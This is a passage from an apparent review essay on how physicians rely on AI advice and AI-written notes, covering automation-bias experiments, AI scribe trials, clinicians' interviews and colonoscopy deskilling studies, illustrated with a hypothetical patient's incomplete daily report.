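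Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with the model's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case that combined the ratings of three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups saw the same errors, so the trial measured the benefit of the warning, not the harm of the errors. But it shows that physicians using a recent model still missed errors that a warning could help them catch.

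Physicians and software can make the same mistake independently, which can lead to overestimates of deference. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. To separate deference from independent mistakes, the researchers hid the assistant's suggestions from the physician in a random selection of the consultations.

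When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounted for about 17 percentage points of the agreement, but the study was too small to rule out that there was no effect (p = 0.09). Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the physician's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately difficult, the physicians could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

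The format of the advice may matter as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with images, either alone or with GPT-4's unaltered output in one of three formats. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 25–31% of cases if they saw only the diagnosis, in 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning, and in 63–80% if they saw it at the top of a ranked list of five possible diagnoses.

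A list resembles the last line of Mrs Berg's report, which offers two possible causes and so suggests that somebody has considered the alternatives. GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in different formats, so these rates are hard to compare. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were also the most accurate, at 12.2 points above those without AI. Their advantage over those shown the other formats disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

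Wrong advice does little harm if it is rare and the physician examines the source material anyway. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with help from *PulmoFoundation*, a model that reads images of lung tissue. The model was wrong in 120 (2.3%). In 12 (0.2% of the total), the pathologist's accuracy fell in a way that met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. As in the EMG trial, though, these specialists' job was to interpret the source material.

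### How much experience protects

The clearest figures on experience come from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
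|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with different levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would not have noticed how vulnerable its junior staff were to wrong suggestions. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were fake and wrong more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, but the run of ten correct ones is realistic, because physicians reading daily clinical reports would also see a series of good ones first.

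Correct advice narrows the gap between less experienced physicians and specialists. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases. The less experienced groups at first did much worse than the blood specialists, but the differences disappeared after everyone had seen an LLM's suggested diagnoses. Whether a daily report is good or bad may therefore matter most for junior physicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with wrong output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

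In the CORA study, physicians' accuracy rose at every level of experience. But the study had only 48 cases in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong, too few to show whether senior physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

### The case for deference

CORA's figures suggest that the physicians may have deferred too little. By the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, while physicians using their own judgment were right in 82.6%. They would have done better by copying every answer, losing the 31 correct answers they kept when CORA disagreed but gaining the 61 correct answers from CORA that they rejected. Even when physicians saw no support in the passages, CORA was right and the physician wrong in 50 cases, and the reverse was true in 25.

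Other trials have found the same pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases, with or without access to an LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, while the LLM alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave a first or a second opinion, but physicians with AI again did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

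*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care* (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, argues that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who correct it will usually make the result worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026) summarises the main evidence, a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI helped where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, people working with it did worse than the AI alone. Medical Economics also notes that Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and that Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

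Those interests are a reason to read the essay carefully, but they do not refute it. The physician Ranji gives a better reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, where he points out that doing well on a measurable task such as diagnosis does not guarantee better care. Copying CORA would also not have been the best strategy. It would have scored 87.5%, while physicians who adopted all of CORA's correct answers and resisted all of its wrong ones would have reached 94.0%. A physician's judgment could add that difference if software or training could help the physician recognise which answers to reject.

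### The Harvard-led emergency-room study

The best evidence from real patients in favor of physicians deferring to AI comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The study used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston. From the same records, OpenAI's o1 model and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of care. Two other physicians graded the lists without being told whether a physician or the model had written them, and could almost never tell. The table gives the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it.

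| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model did better at every stage, and the differences were significant at the first two. The model dates from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. But the physicians never met the patients. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, stresses in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion from text, not to make decisions in real time.

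The result may not carry over to incomplete reports, even though the model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. Every reader at triage knew that information was missing because nobody had collected it yet, but a report that leaves out forty minutes of fast breathing looks complete.

Clinicians had also already chosen which facts to include in the records. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the preprint of the study, lists what the readers received: the triage nurse's note and first vital signs, then the emergency physician's history, examination and reasoning, and finally the admitting team's assessment and plan. If the nurse had left out a sore shoulder, o1 would have had no more information about it than the two physicians. Brodeur and colleagues did not test the effect of removing findings.

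Related work suggests that faulty input can mislead a diagnosing model. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence* (2026), researchers inserted misleading evidence into cases that LLMs were diagnosing step by step. The models' accuracy fell by up to 26.7 points, and their increased confidence in the wrong diagnosis persisted after they had received all the original evidence. The inserted evidence resembles the false statements in Mrs Berg's report, such as the fifteen millilitres, more than the report's omissions.

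At admission, o1 scored 81.6% and the two physicians averaged 74.3%, but missing data could cancel the model's advantage. If a model that reads only the daily report scores 81.6% when the report contains the decisive fact and 20% when it doesn't, while a physician who reads the source data stays at 74.3%, their scores would be equal when about 12% of reports lack that fact. This is a rough estimate, and the 20% is an assumption because nobody has measured it.

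> Accuracy of following the model = 81.6% − (81.6% − 20%) × share of reports that lack the decisive fact

Physicians then do better to follow the model if fewer than about 12% of reports lack the decisive fact, and to read the data themselves if more do.

If the physician does not open the data, she has only the same half page as the model, and the emergency-room result suggests that the model may interpret it better. Deferring to a diagnosing model could also make sense if it read the monitor data and recordings directly. But its advantage would depend on finding the events in them, which was the weak point of the models in the HEARTS benchmark. Diagnosing well from a written record is not evidence that a system writes complete records.

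### Why a silent omission is different

The physicians in the CORA study had already committed to an answer, so a wrong answer from CORA usually produced a visible disagreement and gave them a reason to think again. Physicians reading a daily clinical report lack this advantage, because a report that omits a patient's fast breathing does not contradict anything they believe.

The two reliance measures can't capture this, because both need advice that the physician can adopt or resist. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that studies focused on trust and reliance often fail to show when AI is useful to clinicians. A daily report is useful mainly because it directs attention, and a physician could respond sensibly to every sentence in it but still miss the most important event of the night.

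*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that participants made far fewer prescribing errors when prescribing software gave a correct alert. But they also acted on incorrect alerts (commission errors) and overlooked prescribing mistakes when the software gave no alert (omission errors). Mrs Berg's report could similarly draw attention to her heart rate and away from her breathing.

The closest experiment with AI-written text concerns replies to patients' messages. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. According to Medical Economics, the errors were a misspelled drug name, outdated vaccination advice, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and mistaking a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a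 stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited.

The draft about the blood clot is the most like a report with an omission, because its error was leaving out a warning. The physicians could have found the signs in the patient's short message, which came with the draft. Mrs Berg's physician would have to open another screen and search through 1,440 breathing rates. Physicians would therefore probably miss omissions in daily reports at least as often, although 20 physicians and four errors can't establish a rate.

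In a direct test, physicians would receive a daily clinical report and could open the monitor data and recordings with one click. Researchers would randomly assign whether the report was accurate, contained a false statement or left out an important event, and would record who opened the data and who found the fault. When the report left out an event, the share of physicians who found it would equal *v* × *d* in the model of missed events.

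## Trials in working clinics and clinicians' own accounts

Trials in working clinics have mostly tested AI scribes in outpatient care, and they measured how long clinicians spent on notes and how tired they felt. These trials are only indirect evidence about AI-written daily reports, because the clinicians had seen the patients themselves. Interviews address reasoning more directly, but they record what clinicians believe about their work, which may differ from what they do.

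### Randomised trials of AI scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. The trial randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to work as usual. Computer logs recorded how long physicians spent writing notes, and surveys covered workload and burnout. The table shows the changes compared with usual care, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

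| Outcome | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time writing notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Task load (0–400) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0–4) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Burnout and work environment (10–50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |

Only Nabla saved a measurable amount of time, but physicians with DAX reported at least as much relief, so faster notes can't fully explain it. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. There too, the time saved was probably too small to fully account for the change in burnout. Listening without typing may be less tiring, however long the note takes afterwards. But the UCLA physicians knew whether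 they had a scribe, and hopes for a new tool may have affected their survey answers. Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials need to confirm the survey results.

Medical Economics (2026) reports that the average note in the Nabla group took 4 minutes 30 seconds before the trial and 3 minutes 49 seconds during it. That is a 15% drop, but the trial's estimate of Nabla's effect was only 9.5%, which suggests that physicians without a scribe also became about 6% faster. Without a comparison group, the whole 15% would have looked like Nabla's effect. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six US health systems without a comparison group. Among those in outpatient clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but the study cannot show how much of that fall would have happened anyway.

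Physicians in the UCLA trial used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, each scribed note took about 32% less time. But physicians may have picked the visits that suited the software, so requiring it in every visit might not triple the saving. Simulations have shown larger savings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated primary care visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69%.

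Another randomised trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which all participants eventually get the tool but start at randomly assigned times, so those still waiting serve as the comparison. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports a clinically meaningful fall in burnout scores among 66 clinicians, who started in three waves of 22. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, which appears to summarise the same trial, adds that documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day with no loss of note quality. Professional fulfilment rose slightly, but not significantly.

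The combined evidence is less firm than these results suggest. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, found 13 studies of scribes and workload or burnout, two of them randomised trials. For burnout, the range expected to contain the next study's result still included no effect. The pooled estimate for documentation time was compatible with anything from a large saving to a moderate increase, and two products dominated the studies.

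### The NHS England evaluation

The largest British study is *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by GOSH DRIVE, the innovation unit of Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. NHS England sponsored it. Between May 2024 and April 2025, clinicians used a scribe called Tortus in 17,452 encounters at nine sites, including outpatient clinics, a general practice, an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service. Observers with a timing app sat in with 104 of the clinicians, first while they worked without the scribe and then during 1,068 of these encounters.

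The median share of a consultation that clinicians spent talking to or examining the patient, without doing anything else, rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH led trial of AI scribe technology shows ‘transformative’ benefits* (2025) announced this as "nearly a quarter more time with patients". But the median consultation also became shorter, from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of the minutes themselves:

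> Without the scribe: 70.0% × 18.4 = 12.9 minutes of undivided attention
>
> With the scribe: 86.5% × 16.9 = 14.6 minutes of undivided attention

That is about 14% more time, or an extra minute and three quarters per patient. The gain is still worthwhile, although patients' ratings were not significantly higher with the scribe. Most patients had already been very satisfied, so there was little room for improvement.

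These timings leave out anything the clinician did after the patient had gone. A doctor who typed the note or corrected the scribe's draft at the end of the clinic therefore looked faster than she was. The observations can't show the total time saved or how long clinicians spent checking the drafts.

Hospital records show that emergency department clinicians took about seven minutes less to complete the first note and saw 10.36 patients per shift instead of 9.10. Much of the saved time went to additional patients, and the argument that scribes leave more time for thought depends on how that time is used. In the evaluation's economic model, the main benefit is this extra capacity, valued at £658 million a year across England on the assumption that emergency doctors can use 80% of the saved time to see more people. One mental health clinician worried about this use of the saved time and asked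 whether staff would have to see "patient after patient after patient" with no time to process what they had heard.

The evaluation had no control group, the clinicians volunteered, and the training and software changed during the year. At one of the earliest sites, 86% of the clinicians who answered would not have recommended the scribe. GOSH DRIVE attributes this partly to early problems with training, templates and hardware. The emergency department results came from 24 clinicians at one hospital.

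The evaluation provides even less evidence on whether the notes were accurate. In an earlier phase, with actors as patients, the share of notes that raters judged good or very good rose from 43% to 100%. In the next phase, with 98 real families, the raters found no consistent improvement. They also agreed very poorly with one another, and they may have recognised which documents the software had written. For the nine-site phase, GOSH DRIVE asked clinicians for their opinions instead of scoring quality. Only the ambulance service's telephone team reported quality scores, which were 98.5% with the scribe and 98.2% without it.

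In the detailed results, satisfaction with the accuracy, completeness and relevance of the notes did not change significantly among the 122 clinicians who completed surveys both before and after, although the executive summary lists documentation accuracy among the things clinicians were more satisfied with. Their satisfaction with the time and effort that checking took did improve, which could mean that the drafts were easier to check or that clinicians had started to check them less.

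### Outcomes the trials left out

| Study | Outcomes | Outcome closest to clinical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Note-writing time, task load, exhaustion, work environment, safety, usability | How often physicians noticed clinically significant inaccuracies |
| UW Health and Consultant360 | Burnout, fulfilment, after-hours work, documentation time, note quality | Accuracy of diagnosis codes for billing |
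| *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* | Burnout, task load, after-hours work, urgent access to care | Attention to patients |
| GOSH DRIVE | Direct care, consultation length, patients per shift, task load, patients' and clinicians' experience | Clinicians' descriptions of their own work |

None of these outcomes measures whether clinicians reasoned as well as before, remembered their patients or reached the right diagnosis. Billing codes became more accurate in the stepped-wedge trial, but a code can accurately record a wrong diagnosis, so this does not show that diagnoses improved. Greater attention to the patient might lead to better decisions, as supporters of scribes argue, but none of these trials measured the quality of decisions.

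The trials were designed to test whether scribes relieve overworked clinicians, so it is understandable that they did not measure clinicians' judgment. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* calls for longer studies at several institutions that also measure the quality of care. For now, hospitals have randomised evidence that physicians who use scribes will probably feel less exhausted, but none that their judgment will stay the same.

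### How often clinicians check the drafts

The trials did not report how often clinicians edited a draft or opened the transcript behind it, so the editing data from the University of California, Davis, are still the best measurement.

Clinicians differ in how carefully they say they check AI scribes' notes. Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, analysed 2,267 passages about scribes from clinicians' forums on Reddit. One contributor still reviewed every note and corrected mistakes, missing details and dates. Another wrote that every note needs careful review but doesn't always get it. A third blamed pay and targets, saying that a system that rewards productivity above everything else discourages proofreading. A fourth saved time by accepting the notes as they were, while admitting that they were worse than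 their own dictated notes.

These posts show that some self-described clinicians skip the review, and they suggest why, but they can't be used to estimate how many do. Nobody verified who the contributors were, and the researchers searched for words such as "error", "wrong" and "hallucination", so their sample contains more problems than ordinary use would.

The 55 clinicians whom GOSH DRIVE interviewed described how trust develops. One had stopped taking notes by hand by the end of the second clinic, and another reported in the survey having stopped after the first couple of sessions. Clinicians who stop taking notes can still check what the AI writes, but only against memory and the transcript. Some used the transcript to recover missing details. Others rarely opened it, and one found it so long that it was easier to remember what had happened, which Mrs Berg's physician cannot do.

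Small, obvious errors can keep a reader alert. After a draft said "mother" instead of "father", one clinician became extra careful.

### What clinicians say about their own thinking

Several clinicians in the NHS evaluation said that the scribe saved them thought as well as typing. One said that "a heck of a lot less thinking was required" because the text was already there, and another said that the software "took that thinking away". Both were talking about letters, and both meant this at least partly as praise. They may have been glad to stop hunting for phrases, which does not harm the patient. But the mental health clinician who feared an endless line of patients said that "part of typing it up is processing the information."

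Physicians in intensive care say something similar. For *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues spoke to 52 staff at UCLA's hospitals in 2025, including 18 attending physicians, 10 trainees and 9 nurses. One attending physician called writing the daily note painful but said it helped "to crystallize my thinking". Another often remembered details from the round while rereading a note, sometimes after signing it, and went back to add them. If software wrote the first draft, that physician might still remember details while rereading it, or might find the draft complete enough to sign.

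Few of the 52 staff worried that colleagues would neglect to edit the drafts. Most assumed that clinicians would edit them because they were responsible for the result, although some nurse practitioners and physician assistants raised over-reliance as a concern. These were predictions, as the staff had watched a demonstration of Nabla but no intensive care unit at UCLA was using it yet. In the NHS evaluation, where clinicians had used the software, one feared that busy colleagues would paste the draft straight into the record and miss things.

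Some clinicians believe they think better with a scribe. An ambulance clinician said they asked better questions because they wanted both the patient and the software to understand them. A clinician in the emergency department felt "cognitively cleaner" and less likely to make a mistake, and a colleague pointed out how easy it is to miss something at six in the morning when hungry and tired. The nurse recorded the second spoken note about Mrs Berg at 06:20. A scribe that helped her mention the shoulder would have been useful, provided the next piece of software kept that detail.

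Using a scribe can also change what people say. Clinicians in the NHS evaluation learned to announce findings they would once have noted silently, and one physiotherapy team described this as treating patients "very robotically". In intensive care, some staff expected people to speak more clearly and formally on rounds, while others expected people who felt watched to be less frank. If a nurse keeps a doubt to herself because the conversation is being recorded, it will be missing from every later summary, and comparing the summary with the recording would not reveal it.

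### The German antibiotic adviser

*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with seven physicians from two hospitals who had used an AI system that helps hospital physicians choose antibiotics for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. KINBIOTICS, a German research project, developed the system. Like Mrs Berg's report, it gives advice about hospital patients, but it recommends a treatment instead of summarising a day. The median interview lasted 21 minutes.

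One physician among the seven interviewed could imagine that "people might stop reasoning for themselves" and rely too much on the system instead of thinking about the right diagnosis or treatment. At least one other interviewee shared this concern, since the researchers kept only themes that came up in more than one interview. Most of the seven still expected no loss of autonomy, and one was "not worried" about it at all.

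These views are compatible. Autonomy here means the physician's authority to decide, and all seven agreed that she should keep it. A physician can sign every prescription herself and still have stopped working out which drug is best. Physicians interviewed about autonomy may therefore give reassuring answers even as their habit of reasoning weakens.

The seven also differed on how they would react if the system disagreed with them. One said it would make them feel uncertain and would definitely influence them. Another saw no reason for self-doubt, believing that no AI system could match their experience and values. The interviews do not show whether the second physician resisted the system's advice more often than the first.

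Another physician in these interviews, who spent a lot of time reading, summarising and interpreting data, wanted an AI that would point out problems "without me having to look for the problems myself". That is close to the appeal of a daily clinical report. Such a system would save time if it found every problem, but the physician would no longer do the search that might have revealed what it missed.

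Seven people are too few to show how common any of these opinions is. The study was mainly a test of the interview questions, and its researchers had also taken part in the KINBIOTICS project. Its advantage over most interview studies is that the physicians had used the system they were discussing.

### Surveys of attitudes and worries

Larger surveys can show how common an opinion is, but their results depend heavily on who answers and when. *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 498 German physicians conducted between February 2021 and January 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The survey presented AI mainly as a diagnostic tool, and 61% of the respondents were radiologists. Almost 90% regarded AI as an aid for medical staff. Their main concerns were liability for errors (82.5%) and opaque decisions (75.7%).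 In December 2023 the researchers also interviewed 13 other physicians, and dependency and negligence was one of six themes in the interviews.

Physicians who knew AI better were more enthusiastic and less sceptical, and Heinrichs and colleagues conclude that concerns diminish with familiarity. But each person answered the survey only once, so physicians who were already enthusiastic may have sought out AI. Even if use does reduce concern, physicians might worry less because they have learned the tool's limits or because they have stopped noticing its mistakes.

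Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a US survey published in June 2026 in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The article does not give the number of respondents or the wording of the question, and the wording could matter a great deal. "Are you worried that AI could erode clinical skills?" would probably get more agreement than "Have you become worse at anything since you started using AI?" The percentages measure worry, and they do not separate respondents who may have noticed a change in themselves from those who had only read about the danger.

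### Why people may not notice their own over-reliance

Self-report is the right way to measure exhaustion, because exhaustion is a feeling. Interviews also reveal workarounds and reasons that computer logs don't contain, such as the pressure to skip proofreading. But clinicians can misjudge even their own working time. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported that the scribe saved them hours of record-keeping outside clinic each week. The logs of the most frequent users showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The survey and the logs covered somewhat different people and tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

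Over-reliance is much harder for physicians to judge than time, because a report seems complete to a physician who has missed an omission. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported noticing clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 on a five-point scale for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla), but that answer depends on how carefully they looked. Suppose that 20 of every 100 notes contain an error and that a physician who checks a note finds the error 70% of the time. She will find about 13 errors if she checks 90 of the notes, but only about three if she checks 20, and may then conclude that the software is excellent. We therefore can't tell from a survey whether fewer reported errors mean better software or less checking.

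Measures of mental effort have a similar weakness. In the NHS evaluation, the median score on a standard task-load questionnaire fell from 5.83 to 5.08. The score would fall if the scribe took over clerical work, but also if clinicians thought less about their patients. Clinicians' ratings of their own performance on the same questionnaire did not change significantly, but the evaluation did not check their performance independently.

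Clinicians also tend to describe over-reliance as something other people do. The German physician spoke of what "people" might do, and the NHS clinician of what busy colleagues might do. Both may check drafts carefully themselves. But clinicians who sign drafts unread have professional and legal reasons not to say so, and those who read them carelessly may believe they are checking them.

Physicians would find a gradual loss of skill the hardest change to report, because they need the skill to notice that it has faded. If Mrs Berg's physician had become worse at reading monitor data, she could open the breathing curve, overlook the forty minutes and become more confident that the report was complete.

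## Studies of skill after regular use of AI

Since physicians may not notice their own skills fading, researchers have to test them with the software switched off. The best-known test comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician (the endoscopist) guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The colonoscopy studies test whether experienced physicians get worse at a visual search after software starts helping with it. None of them involved written summaries, and spotting a growth on live video is a different task from reading a night of monitor data.

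### The Polish colonoscopy study

Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres installed AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them. The centres were taking part in a trial of AI in cancer screening, so the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before AI software arrived with 648 that the same endoscopists performed without it in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, while staff were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

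| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The adenoma detection rate, the main outcome (first row), fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The journal's linked commentary, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". The study came closer to a direct measurement than anything before it because it followed the same clinicians working without AI on real patients, rather than asking them to rate their own skill. The detection rate matters to patients because those whose endoscopists find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

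If AI caused the whole fall, these endoscopists became about a fifth less likely to find an adenoma in a patient who had one. In the model of missed events, the same proportional fall would lower *d* from 0.7 to 0.55. A physician who usually opens the data would then miss 27% of events instead of 20%.

### Objections to the study

The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the decline. The later patients included more men (45.4% instead of 38.0%) and were slightly younger (a median of 59 years instead of 62). Men tend to have more adenomas and younger people fewer, so these differences would tend to have opposite effects on detection. Adjusting for them barely changed the result.

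A change in where the patients came from is harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The endoscopists weren't necessarily busier, because these counts leave out the screening examinations that had stopped. But the new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways. There are also no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they may have been hurrying. Budzyń and colleagues list both problems as limitations.

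In the same months, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced. Their attention may have slipped so far that AI could not make up for it. Or that winter's patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain much of the apparent deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation and suggest that trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit, because using it had already affected the endoscopists in the comparison groups.

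The fall was also uneven across endoscopists. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have been about 26.4%, so they account for roughly two thirds of the drop. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest at the start. Unusually high scores tend to drop at the next measurement whatever happens in between, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may have contributed.

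The lack of a significant fall in the other two outcomes is weaker evidence against real skill loss than *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) suggests. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by 20%, almost exactly in line with the detection rate, but the fall missed significance (p = 0.071) because such counts vary more from patient to patient. The flat figure for advanced adenomas is more informative, since it suggests that the endoscopists mainly missed smaller, less dangerous growths.

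Budzyń and colleagues chose a three-month window so that fewer other things would change, and they argue that the performance of such experienced endoscopists would not have changed on its own in that time. The short window and the endoscopists' experience also make it less likely that they lost a skill built up over decades. The researchers suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated, focused and responsible when they had to work without AI. They cite a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. A fall in effort harms patients just as much, but it may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

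In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". For example, an endoscopist who leaves the spotting to software may take more care to expose the whole bowel wall. The study didn't measure whether anything else improved. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that the study had understated the harm because it did not count sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas and are harder to spot. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for these lesions. They said their study was meant to generate hypotheses and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

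### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

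| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. The inexperienced endoscopists seem to have kept part of their gain, but it almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom performed only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. Three of the six experienced endoscopists got better and three got worse, as one would expect from chance.

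This is good evidence against a large and lasting loss, but not against a smaller one. For the experienced group, the confidence interval still includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. That group also gained nothing from AI while using it, so they may never have come to depend on it. And the outcome excluded polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive endoscopist would be most likely to miss.

The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the software is gone. That would be little help on a hospital ward where physicians read a report every morning that leaves out something important one morning in fifty. They would need their unaided skill that same morning, without weeks to recover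 it, so the Polish study is closer to their situation.

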